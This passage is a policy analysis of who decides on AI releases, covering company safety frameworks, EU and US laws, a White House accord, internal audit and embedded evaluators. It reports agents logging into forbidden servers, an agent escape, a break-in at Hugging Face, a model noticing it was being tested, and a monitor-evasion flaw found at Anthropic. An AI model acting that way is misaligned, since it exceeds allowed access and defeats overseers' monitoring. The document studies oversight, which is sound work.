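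Meta has a separate risk review for all new products, and it has automated part of that work. According to IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, product teams were to fill in a questionnaire, and an AI system would give them an "instant decision" that listed risks and the measures they must take before launch. Sherman, a Meta representative, said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". Both accounts can be true if a person checks the list, but an employee who receives an instant answer has less reason to look for risks missing from it. There is no published evidence that Meta uses this automated process for the severe risks of its most powerful models.

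### Risk owners at xAI

xAI writes that it designates "risk owners", who are responsible for reducing particular risks and watching for critical incidents. Warnings can reach the company through red teaming, automatic alerts, users, public posts on the social network X, or employees who escalate a concern. The incident rules do not give the owners' names or ranks, or explain what an owner may do when a product manager disagrees.

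xAI's rules depend heavily on judgement. The company will develop or release a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. If keeping a system running would "materially and unjustifiably" increase a risk, xAI may shut it down temporarily. It is unclear from the published wording whether a risk owner can order a stop or only advise.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 31 December, covered two broad categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. The June 2026 version has four main areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. None of them names the kind of harm behind the scandal over Grok's sexualised images in early 2026, although xAI may assess other risks too. A tester who had seen such images before the scandal could have escalated them, but would have had trouble pointing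 to a rule that required a decision.

The Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. This is a serious charge, but it is weaker evidence than a head count would be. xAI did not answer the institute's survey, and a company that publishes little can have more or fewer safety staff than it appears to from outside. Designating risk owners achieves nothing if they lack the time or colleagues to run the tests.

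The institute also complained that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision on deployment. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, four weeks before the new framework took effect. The new framework partly fills this gap by making an acceptable result a condition of release, but it leaves open who judges the result.

### Three log-ins under three sets of rules

These differences matter in the earlier invented example, where a coding agent logged in to a forbidden server in three of ten runs. Its tester wants the company to withhold the agent from engineers until someone fixes it.

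At Google DeepMind, the need for prior approval would partly depend on how the engineers planned to use the agent. If it had reached the tracked level for evading oversight and they wanted it to automate AI research, the governance function would first have to accept the remaining risk. The log-ins would be evidence of how the agent tends to behave. If they wanted it only for ordinary programming, the framework would not require prior approval, though the company would still assess such a model's risks periodically. An agent below every level counts as acceptable under the framework, whatever it did on the server.

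Meta counts use by its own staff as a form of deployment, although some of its requirements apply only to other forms. Its tests for loss of control begin with a simple checkpoint, such as whether a model can consistently complete programming tasks that take a professional two hours or more. An agent that passes goes on to harder tests of whether it can deceive evaluators or evade monitoring, and the log-ins could affect its overall rating at that stage. If the rating were high, the tester would have good grounds to demand a retest, because Meta must validate the safeguards before deployment. Meta would require no specific safeguards against loss of control for an agent that failed the checkpoint, even though a fairly weak agent can use a stolen password.

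The tester at xAI could report the log-ins as an employee concern, and a risk owner might investigate, but she could not be sure that they counted as a critical incident. Google DeepMind and Meta do not give a tester in her position the right to stop the work, and they set no deadline for answering her. xAI's incident rules include neither the right nor a deadline.

### What the ratings measure

The December 2025 study *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is the most detailed comparison of such documents. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They explained each of the 780 scores and supported it with quotations. One of the four groups of criteria is governance, which covers who decides, who may challenge the decision,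 what auditors and the board do, and what the company publishes.

Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. The median governance score was 20 per cent, but a company that matched the best practice among its competitors on each governance criterion would have scored 75 per cent. That gap was wider than in the other three groups of criteria. The researchers suggest that governance can borrow from older industries, whereas analysing the risks of AI may need methods that do not exist yet. A company can therefore name the body that accepts its risks before those methods are developed.

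Anthropic scored 75 per cent on the criterion of having a dedicated executive risk officer. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 per cent for mentioning a related role, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal audit. The researchers also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like a pause, and that it was unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

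The study grades what companies have written rather than what they do, as its researchers acknowledge. A company gets no credit for a powerful risk officer it never mentions, but it keeps its marks for good rules it ignores. Anthropic came first despite the eleven-month gap in its biological weapons filters, which nobody could have found by reading its policy. The scores are also partly out of date, because Meta has since named its two decision-makers, Google DeepMind has added its short governance section, and xAI has rewritten its framework.

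The newer *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, also covers some conduct. The Future of Life Institute collected public evidence and survey answers on 37 indicators, and seven experts graded nine companies in six areas. Each expert chose how to weight the evidence, and the institute averaged the grades.

| Company | Safety framework | Governance and accountability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
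| Anthropic | B- | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D | F | F |

Meta's rules on who decides are clearer than Google DeepMind's, but they aren't part of what its D+ for governance measures. Three of the four indicators in that column concern whistleblowing, and the fourth concerns the company's structure and mandate. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but marked the company down for suppressing dissent, including by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The rules on who decides belong under safety frameworks, where governance is one of four indicators. Google DeepMind scores a third of a grade higher than Meta there. Because the experts chose their own weights, that gap is too small to show that Google DeepMind's decision rules are better.

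The whistleblowing grade may still be more useful to a tester. She can tell from Meta's framework which two executives will decide on her finding, but the dispute over non-disparagement gives her reason to wonder what would happen if she objected publicly.

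## Laws that require named roles and internal reporting

An AI developer can rewrite its own safety framework, as Google DeepMind did when it stopped naming the councils that approved its response plans. Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois limit this freedom somewhat by making the largest developers explain how they manage severe risks. Some of the laws also regulate how employees' warnings are handled. None gives an internal testing team stop authority. A voluntary accord that six companies signed with the White House in September 2026 calls for arrangements similar to those in the laws.

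| Rules | Companies covered | Information that must move inside the company | Stop authority | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Assurance about risk management, to the board or a similar body; no set interval | No named person; the company may not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
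| California, SB 53 | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Anonymous staff reports and the company's responses, to officers and directors every quarter | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Mainly large frontier developers, defined by revenue | No staff reporting channel | None | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 (in stages from January 2027) | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Confidential staff reports | None | A separate limit for repeat violations |
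| White House accord | Six signatories | Reports from control teams and auditors, to a board committee | None stated | None |

### Four kinds of responsibility in the EU

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large cyberattacks or a loss of human control over a model. The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted for the European Commission. Companies can sign the Code or show compliance with the Act another way. Following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

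The chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. Oversight of the company's risk management belongs to a committee of the board or another independent body. Ownership belongs to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. They manage the risk and the response to serious incidents, and they delegate parts of this work to managers below them. Support and monitoring, which includes carrying out risk assessments, belongs to a different executive, such as a chief risk officer. Assurance could belong to a head of internal audit, who would check whether all this works and tell the board.

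A signatory that follows this division can presume it has met the requirement, but may choose another structure that suits it better. Smaller companies have a lighter version.

An internal safety testing team would fit best under support and monitoring. The executive in charge of it must not also be responsible for research or product development, which helps protect testers from a manager who has to meet a launch date. OpenAI, which signed the Code, moved its safety work into its research organisation in July 2026. If the executive responsible for monitoring risk also runs research, OpenAI cannot rely on the presumption and would have to show that its arrangement is good enough.

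Under the chapter, the people with these responsibilities also need staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge. Before a release, the company must tell the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models, what access and resources its internal evaluation teams had. The AI Office could then ask about a test period as short as GPT-4o's.

The measure on risk culture is less strict. It lists indicators of a healthy culture rather than separate duties, so a company could fall short on one and still satisfy the measure. The indicators include letting staff challenge decisions, giving risk assessors enough independence, acting appropriately on internal reports, and telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year. The company should also not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information they reasonably believe to be true about systemic risks.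 Another indicator is an anonymous survey on whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns, which could reach people who have so far kept quiet.

### Who decides under the Code

The Code's strictest rule applies to the company as a whole. A signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. Otherwise it must reduce the risks and assess them again, and withhold or withdraw the model where necessary. The chapter does not specify who in the company decides whether the risks are acceptable. A company could leave that decision to its chief executive, with the testers as advisers, and still comply.

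The company must, however, explain the decision to the AI Office. Its report on each model has to justify accepting the risks, include all relevant test results, and describe how the company decided to proceed. Samwald and colleagues also ask for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the AI Office can judge the results. The company must say whether outside evaluators influenced the decision, but the chapter doesn't require it to report objections from its own testers. The AI Office could still find out about them, because signatories must keep track of their key risk decisions and show them on request.

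These duties are weaker for models that only employees use. A full assessment is due by the time a model goes on the market, and until then companies can rely on lighter tests at trigger points they choose. If the coding agent from the earlier invented example were used only inside the company, the ban on proceeding with unacceptable risks would cover its use, but the AI Office might never receive a report on it.

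The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, such as damage to someone's health. The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The Code's wording leaves unclear whether that means when its security team knows or when its executives do, a question that also matters for the reporting rule Australia plans after the Medicare breach. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make lawyers less inclined to delay one.

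### Signatories and the Commission's powers

Kroet (2025) reports that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many signatories make smaller models that this chapter does not cover. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have duties on systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site that tracks the Act.

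Meta has the same obligations under the Act as the signatories but lacks the legal certainty that Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) describes as a benefit of signing the Code. When the Commission published the first list, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The AI Office would have to work out whether Meta, by naming two executives to decide on deployment, achieves what the Code's four-part division is meant to achieve.

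The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, demand access to a model and order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also impose fines. By early December it had held these powers for four months, which is little time for a contested case to reach a fine or a recall.

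### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists its four main duties: publishing a safety framework, publishing a report before releasing a new model, sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and reporting critical safety incidents. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the heaviest obligations fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who have 15 days to report an incident.

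The framework must describe the internal governance that ensures the developer carries out its own risk procedures. It must also explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. The developer must then follow the framework it publishes. The law doesn't require a risk officer, a safety committee or any particular division of power, so a framework that leaves every decision to the chief executive would be lawful.

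The company must also send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. Summaries are due every three months, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The law does not require the company to send the summary to its own board, so state officials could know more about a risk than the company's directors do.

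#### Which employees are protected

SB 53 protects "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition fits internal safety testers well, but it may not cover an outside contractor or an engineer who notices strange log-ins while working on a product. The engineer could still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of the law.

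California law protects a covered employee who reports a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act. These recipients do not include journalists or the public. Whether the law would help the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 therefore depends partly on what they disclosed and to whom, and the public facts do not establish either.

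The second ground may be more useful to testers. Three log-ins to a neighbouring server are unlikely to show a specific danger of 50 deaths. But suppose the company's framework promises that no agent will go into internal use until someone has fixed and retested every case of unauthorised access. If a manager releases the agent anyway, the company has broken its own framework and therefore the law, so the tester's report is protected. A vaguer promise would protect her much less, and she probably had no say in drafting the framework.

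Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person.

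Anthropic updates its board at the same quarterly interval. Meta plans to send all reports to its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk, which is harder to reconcile with the purpose of the last rule. The law removes the duty to inform an accused officer but does not clearly forbid doing so, so Meta's procedure might be legal even when an executive receives a complaint against himself.

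Quarterly reporting is also slow compared with the pace of AI testing. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks after the security alert of 27 June 2026. An employee who used the anonymous channel on the day of the alert might not have received a first update until late July, and the directors could have learned of the report in September. The channel can reveal a pattern of ignored warnings, but a tester who wants to prevent an incident the following week has to go to a manager or the attorney general.

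If a company retaliates, the employee can sue. According to PRIA, another site that summarises bills, courts can shift the burden of proof to the employer and quickly issue temporary orders. Such an order could help a tester the company has just removed from a project, since a ruling two years later would come long after the model's release.

The EU has a separate whistleblower law, which also applies to breaches of the AI Act. It requires companies with at least 50 workers to acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give a substantive response within three months. It also covers contractors, so it protects a wider group than SB 53. A tester employed in San Francisco by an American company may gain little from it.

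### New York, Illinois and two more Californian proposals

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a framework with details of their internal governance, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The state attorney general can enforce some of the duties. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new state office can also write further rules, so it might one day require more detail about who decides.

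The final law does less for internal testers than the earlier drafts. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the law omits outside audits and whistleblower protection, and sets lower fines than the original proposal. New York's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report a legal violation or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

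Illinois kept both elements that New York dropped. Its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers must regularly send summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state's emergency agency and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

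The main addition in Illinois's law is an annual independent audit. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026), published before the governor signed the bill, reports that companies must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. They must also publish a redacted version and send copies to the emergency agency and the attorney general. An auditor could compare the company's account of its governance with what happened to particular findings. The whistleblower rules begin in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties don't start until a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

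Two other Californian bills also concern outside assessors. As first proposed in 2025, SB 813 allowed private organisations designated by the attorney general to certify AI models, and AB 1405 provided for a state register of AI auditors. These outsiders might read internal findings, but neither original proposal gave a company's own testers any power over a release.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Accord has four layers. The companies monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment. Each company empowers an internal team to make sure these controls work and that someone fixes problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same controls, and an independent committee of the board oversees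 the whole system.

The accord gives directors more direct access to findings than the state laws do. The board committee is to "receive reports from the teams operating the controls", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). SB 53 guarantees that directors hear about anonymous complaints, but not about ordinary test results. Under the accord, a finding could reach directors without anyone accusing the company of breaking the law.

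The accord's wording on the internal team is less helpful. The team must ensure that others fix problems, which seems to require some power over a manager who refuses. But the published text does not give the team the right to hold a release, or specify what happens if the two disagree. It also does not require the team to be separate from the people who develop the model.

After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

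The accord also sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company could meet every deadline with a small team and a narrow audit. The accord has no penalty for a signatory that ignores it altogether, although regulators might treat a false public claim of compliance as deceptive.

### Do these laws change who decides?

Critics can object that such rules produce paperwork without changing who makes the release decision, and much in the texts supports this objection. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the Illinois audits with earlier reliance on developers' own documents and self-reported compliance. Templates make such documents even easier to write. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which draws mainly on the EU Code, has a ready-made section on responsibility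 for risk. This template can help a company that wants to organise the work properly, but another company could fill in the same headings without giving its testers any new access or influence.

The state can enforce a published role or procedure. Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own safety framework risked mainly embarrassment. In California it can now face a civil penalty for breaking the framework, and the law firm ZwillGen warns that misleading statements may also bring liability. A tester can now tell a manager that skipping a promised retest is illegal as well as unwise, and the legal department has a reason to support her.

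This approach holds a company only to what its framework says. OpenAI's published rules let the chief executive overrule the Safety Advisory Group or decide without its advice. California could hardly penalise OpenAI for either, because the company would be following its framework. Google DeepMind leaves certain decisions to an "appropriate governance function", so a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the wrong people had decided. Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less. The EU rules partly counter this, because the AI Office gets the unredacted framework and an explanation of each decision to proceed.

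The American penalties are small, too. A fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just exceeds California's threshold, and far less for the leading developers. An EU fine could be 15 times as high for the same company. A court case could still harm a developer more than the fine, since the developer might have to hand over internal messages showing who knew about a finding.

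These laws leave the decision with management, as critics say, but regulators, and in some cases directors, are now more likely to learn when a manager ignores a finding. A law could go further, without giving testers a veto, by requiring each framework to name the person who can order a halt and requiring the company to tell its board within days whenever an executive rejects the testers' advice.

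States have had little chance to enforce these requirements. The New York and Illinois laws do not apply until January 2027 at the earliest. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is worth following because its untested allegations show what a claim under SB 53 might need. OpenAI gave investigators a higher count of incidents than it reported publicly. If the two counts are comparable, the gap could matter under the ban on misleading statements.

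The complaint also alleges a two-hour delay in stopping a training run after an agent escaped. OpenAI had published its 30-minute pause rule only in a technical report. If it had put the rule in its safety framework, the delay alone might have been a violation.

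## Internal audit and embedded outside evaluators

When a safety team's finding stalls, outsiders usually learn about it from the company itself. Internal audit and embedded evaluators are two ways to check the company's account. Internal auditors are employees who work independently of management and tell the board whether risk controls work. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work at a developer with access close to that of its own staff. Neither group decides whether to release a model, but both can find out what happened to a tester's warning.

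### Where a testing team belongs in the three lines model

The Institute of Internal Auditors publishes the three lines model, which many banks use to divide responsibility for risk. The first line is the people whose work creates the risk, such as the researchers who train a model and the managers who launch it. They are responsible for managing that risk. The second line monitors the risk, advises the first line and challenges its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board, usually through an audit committee. The EU's Code of Practice divides responsibilities in much the same way.

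Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), applied the model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). He argued that it could reveal risks nobody was covering and help the board oversee management.

A testing team's line depends on whom it answers to. If the head of a product team sets a tester's pay and tasks, she is in the first line, even if her job title includes "safety". She is in the second line if she answers to a head of risk who runs neither research nor products. Either way, she belongs to management, and the chief executive can overrule her or cut her team's budget. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has the same limitation, because the company's leadership appoints its members.

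Moving testers into internal audit would protect them better, but the company would lose much of their help. Testers advise on safeguards, recommend conditions for a release and retest fixes. If they did this as auditors, they would later have to judge their own advice. The company therefore needs testers close enough to the work to influence it, and a few other people to check whether the testers' advice was followed.

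In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett argues that auditors could identify ineffective safety practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and receive reports from whistleblowers. He has also acknowledged that audit adds friction and that there is little empirical evidence for these benefits.

### Tracing thirty findings

An auditor would not need to repeat the tests. In the hypothetical case of the coding agent that logged in to a forbidden server, the auditor would check whether the team lead reached the head of research within two working days. The auditor would also look for the recorded reason for letting engineers use the agent, and for a retest dated before anyone restored its network connection.

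He could do the same for 30 findings chosen at random from the past year. If one finding in ten had stalled, his sample would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But a sample of recorded findings cannot include an odd result that a tester never wrote down. To look for those, he would have to start from the raw test logs and ask why some failures had no entry in the register.

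This kind of check is too slow to stop an attack in progress. An audit in the spring of 2026 could not have prevented the 27 June decision to let OpenAI's cyber test continue, but the auditors could have told the board that nobody had written down who was allowed to pause a test or approve a restart. OpenAI made plans to close that gap only after the break-in at Hugging Face.

Most of the developers in SaferAI's comparison received no credit for involving internal audit. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, so a developer that lists there will need internal auditors anyway. Those auditors may focus on the accounts unless the board asks them to examine safety decisions and hires people who can understand safety test logs.

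### Evidence from banks and NASA

The best-known data on the standing of risk staff come from banking. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored the strength and independence of risk management at more than 70 large American bank holding companies. The score covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

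Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better operating results during it. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

The timing makes it less likely that losses drove the scores, but a cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans. In that case, promoting the risk officer at a reckless bank would achieve less than the figures suggest. The study also covers only the second line, so it supports giving the head of a testing team high rank and pay but is not evidence for internal audit. Banks can check a risk officer's warnings against thousands of loans that went bad, but AI developers have no similar record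 of the catastrophes their testers are trying to prevent.

NASA's experience is closer to the testers' situation. A piece of foam struck the space shuttle Columbia's wing during its launch in January 2003. Engineers asked three times for pictures of the damage, but managers did not obtain any, and the shuttle broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven people on board. The board that investigated the accident found that the engineers had been left to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. It considered NASA's organisational culture as much to blame as the foam.

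The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and approve every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA set up such an authority and later reorganised it.

A disagreement in June 2006 showed how the new independence worked. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off again. The agency's administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and overruled them. They did not appeal, since the crew could have sheltered at the International Space Station if the shuttle had been damaged. The shuttle returned safely. Unlike the engineers' objections before the Challenger launch, the 2006 objections reached the person who made the final decision.

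The shuttle's later safety record is weak evidence that it became safer. It flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew, but at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two in three.

An AI company could copy the separate budget and the freedom from launch dates fairly easily. Control over exceptions is harder to copy because it depends on having firm requirements. A technical authority could control exceptions to Meta's automatic rule on harder hacking tests, for example, but a framework that only requires executives to find a risk acceptable leaves no exceptions to approve. NASA also launched only a few shuttles a year, while a developer may start thousands of test runs in a day, so a technical authority would have to limit its attention to large training runs, restarts after incidents and releases.

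### The case for letting outsiders in

Outside testers have mostly worked with a nearly finished model over an internet connection. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Tests of a finished model can also miss what happened in training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the model's written remarks about being tested rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent during one stage of training.

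The September 2026 paper, led by researchers at GovAI, proposes that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or as senior alignment researchers. The evaluators would examine how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents can access, and whether models behave as intended throughout training and use. A developer that refused a request for information would have to tell the evaluators why. The evaluators would work continuously, so they could return to a fault and test the fix.

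The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months, listing the recommendations the developer had not yet carried out. The developer could remove narrowly defined sensitive information but not findings that were merely embarrassing. The evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affected their conclusions.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also proposes how the developer should respond to the report. One senior employee with responsibility for safety would be formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The developer would then publish its planned response and report on its progress.

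A trial at Anthropic in March 2026 suggests that such access can reveal faults that remote testers would miss. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Changing a single software setting made the agents' activity appear to come from a different source, so the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The published account does not mention any test of how staff responded to alerts, the part that matters most for whether findings lead to action.

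### What Anthropic and OpenAI have put into practice

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, whatever its competitors did. He saw them as a way to verify that developers follow the safety practices they publicly describe. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

The negotiations that followed were difficult. Both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. The companies feared leaks of trade secrets, but that information can be essential to judging a model's risks.

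Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish their assessments without prior approval. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, and METR can dispute them publicly without revealing the withheld text.

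Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. The company is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, in the lowest. SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. Anthropic also lists independence, including financial independence, among its requirements. Accenture is large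 enough to survive losing one client, but the managers of the joint business would still have a reason to dislike a harsh report.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on a test of the company's monitors. Transluce will study whether OpenAI's alignment tests miss anything, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement thezvi compares to contract work.

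The Apollo agreement is the most fully described of the four. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six for four months. The table compares the agreement's terms with METR's terms at Anthropic and with the GovAI-led proposal.

| Question | *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators see? | What staff doing similar work can see, plus anything else unless the developer gives a reason | Roughly what the risk assessment teams see, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Material on agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI may withhold some for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
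| Which employees can they talk to? | Relevant staff, in interviews, meetings and message channels | Staff, under Anthropic's description of employee-like access | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| What can they publish? | Detailed reports at least quarterly | Assessments without prior approval | Two reports |
| What can the developer remove? | Narrowly defined sensitive information | Narrowly defined information; METR can object publicly | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding because it is unfavourable |

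The terms for employee conversations could determine whether a tester's complaint becomes public. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts an embedded assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An unapproved tester who believed her manager had buried a finding therefore could not discuss it privately with Apollo.

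Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI's concern is reasonable, because a casual remark may be mistaken. But testers' doubts about a launch often exist only in conversation, and the rule lets the company keep them out of a public report. In October, METR had asked developers to allow private staff interviews.

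Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She told the broadcaster that employees tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the terms fall short of what Altman promised in September.

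The results will take time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on site. Even if that work began on 13 November, the day of the announcement, it could not have ended before Christmas. Apollo had not given a start date, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and its four months at OpenAI would last until at least mid-March 2027.

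### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the most detailed public example of embedded work so far. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists its terms and limitations alongside its findings. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

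| Visit in 2026 | Why they came | Transcripts of agents' work | Limit on AI analysis, in tokens (fragments of text) per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | The planned investigation | About 285, chosen for signs of intrusion | 40 million |
| 5–6 August | To clarify how OpenAI had put the data together and run more experiments | The same set | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | To fill gaps noted in their second draft | A further, overlapping set of 1,196, from agents that had used the main message board | 400 million |

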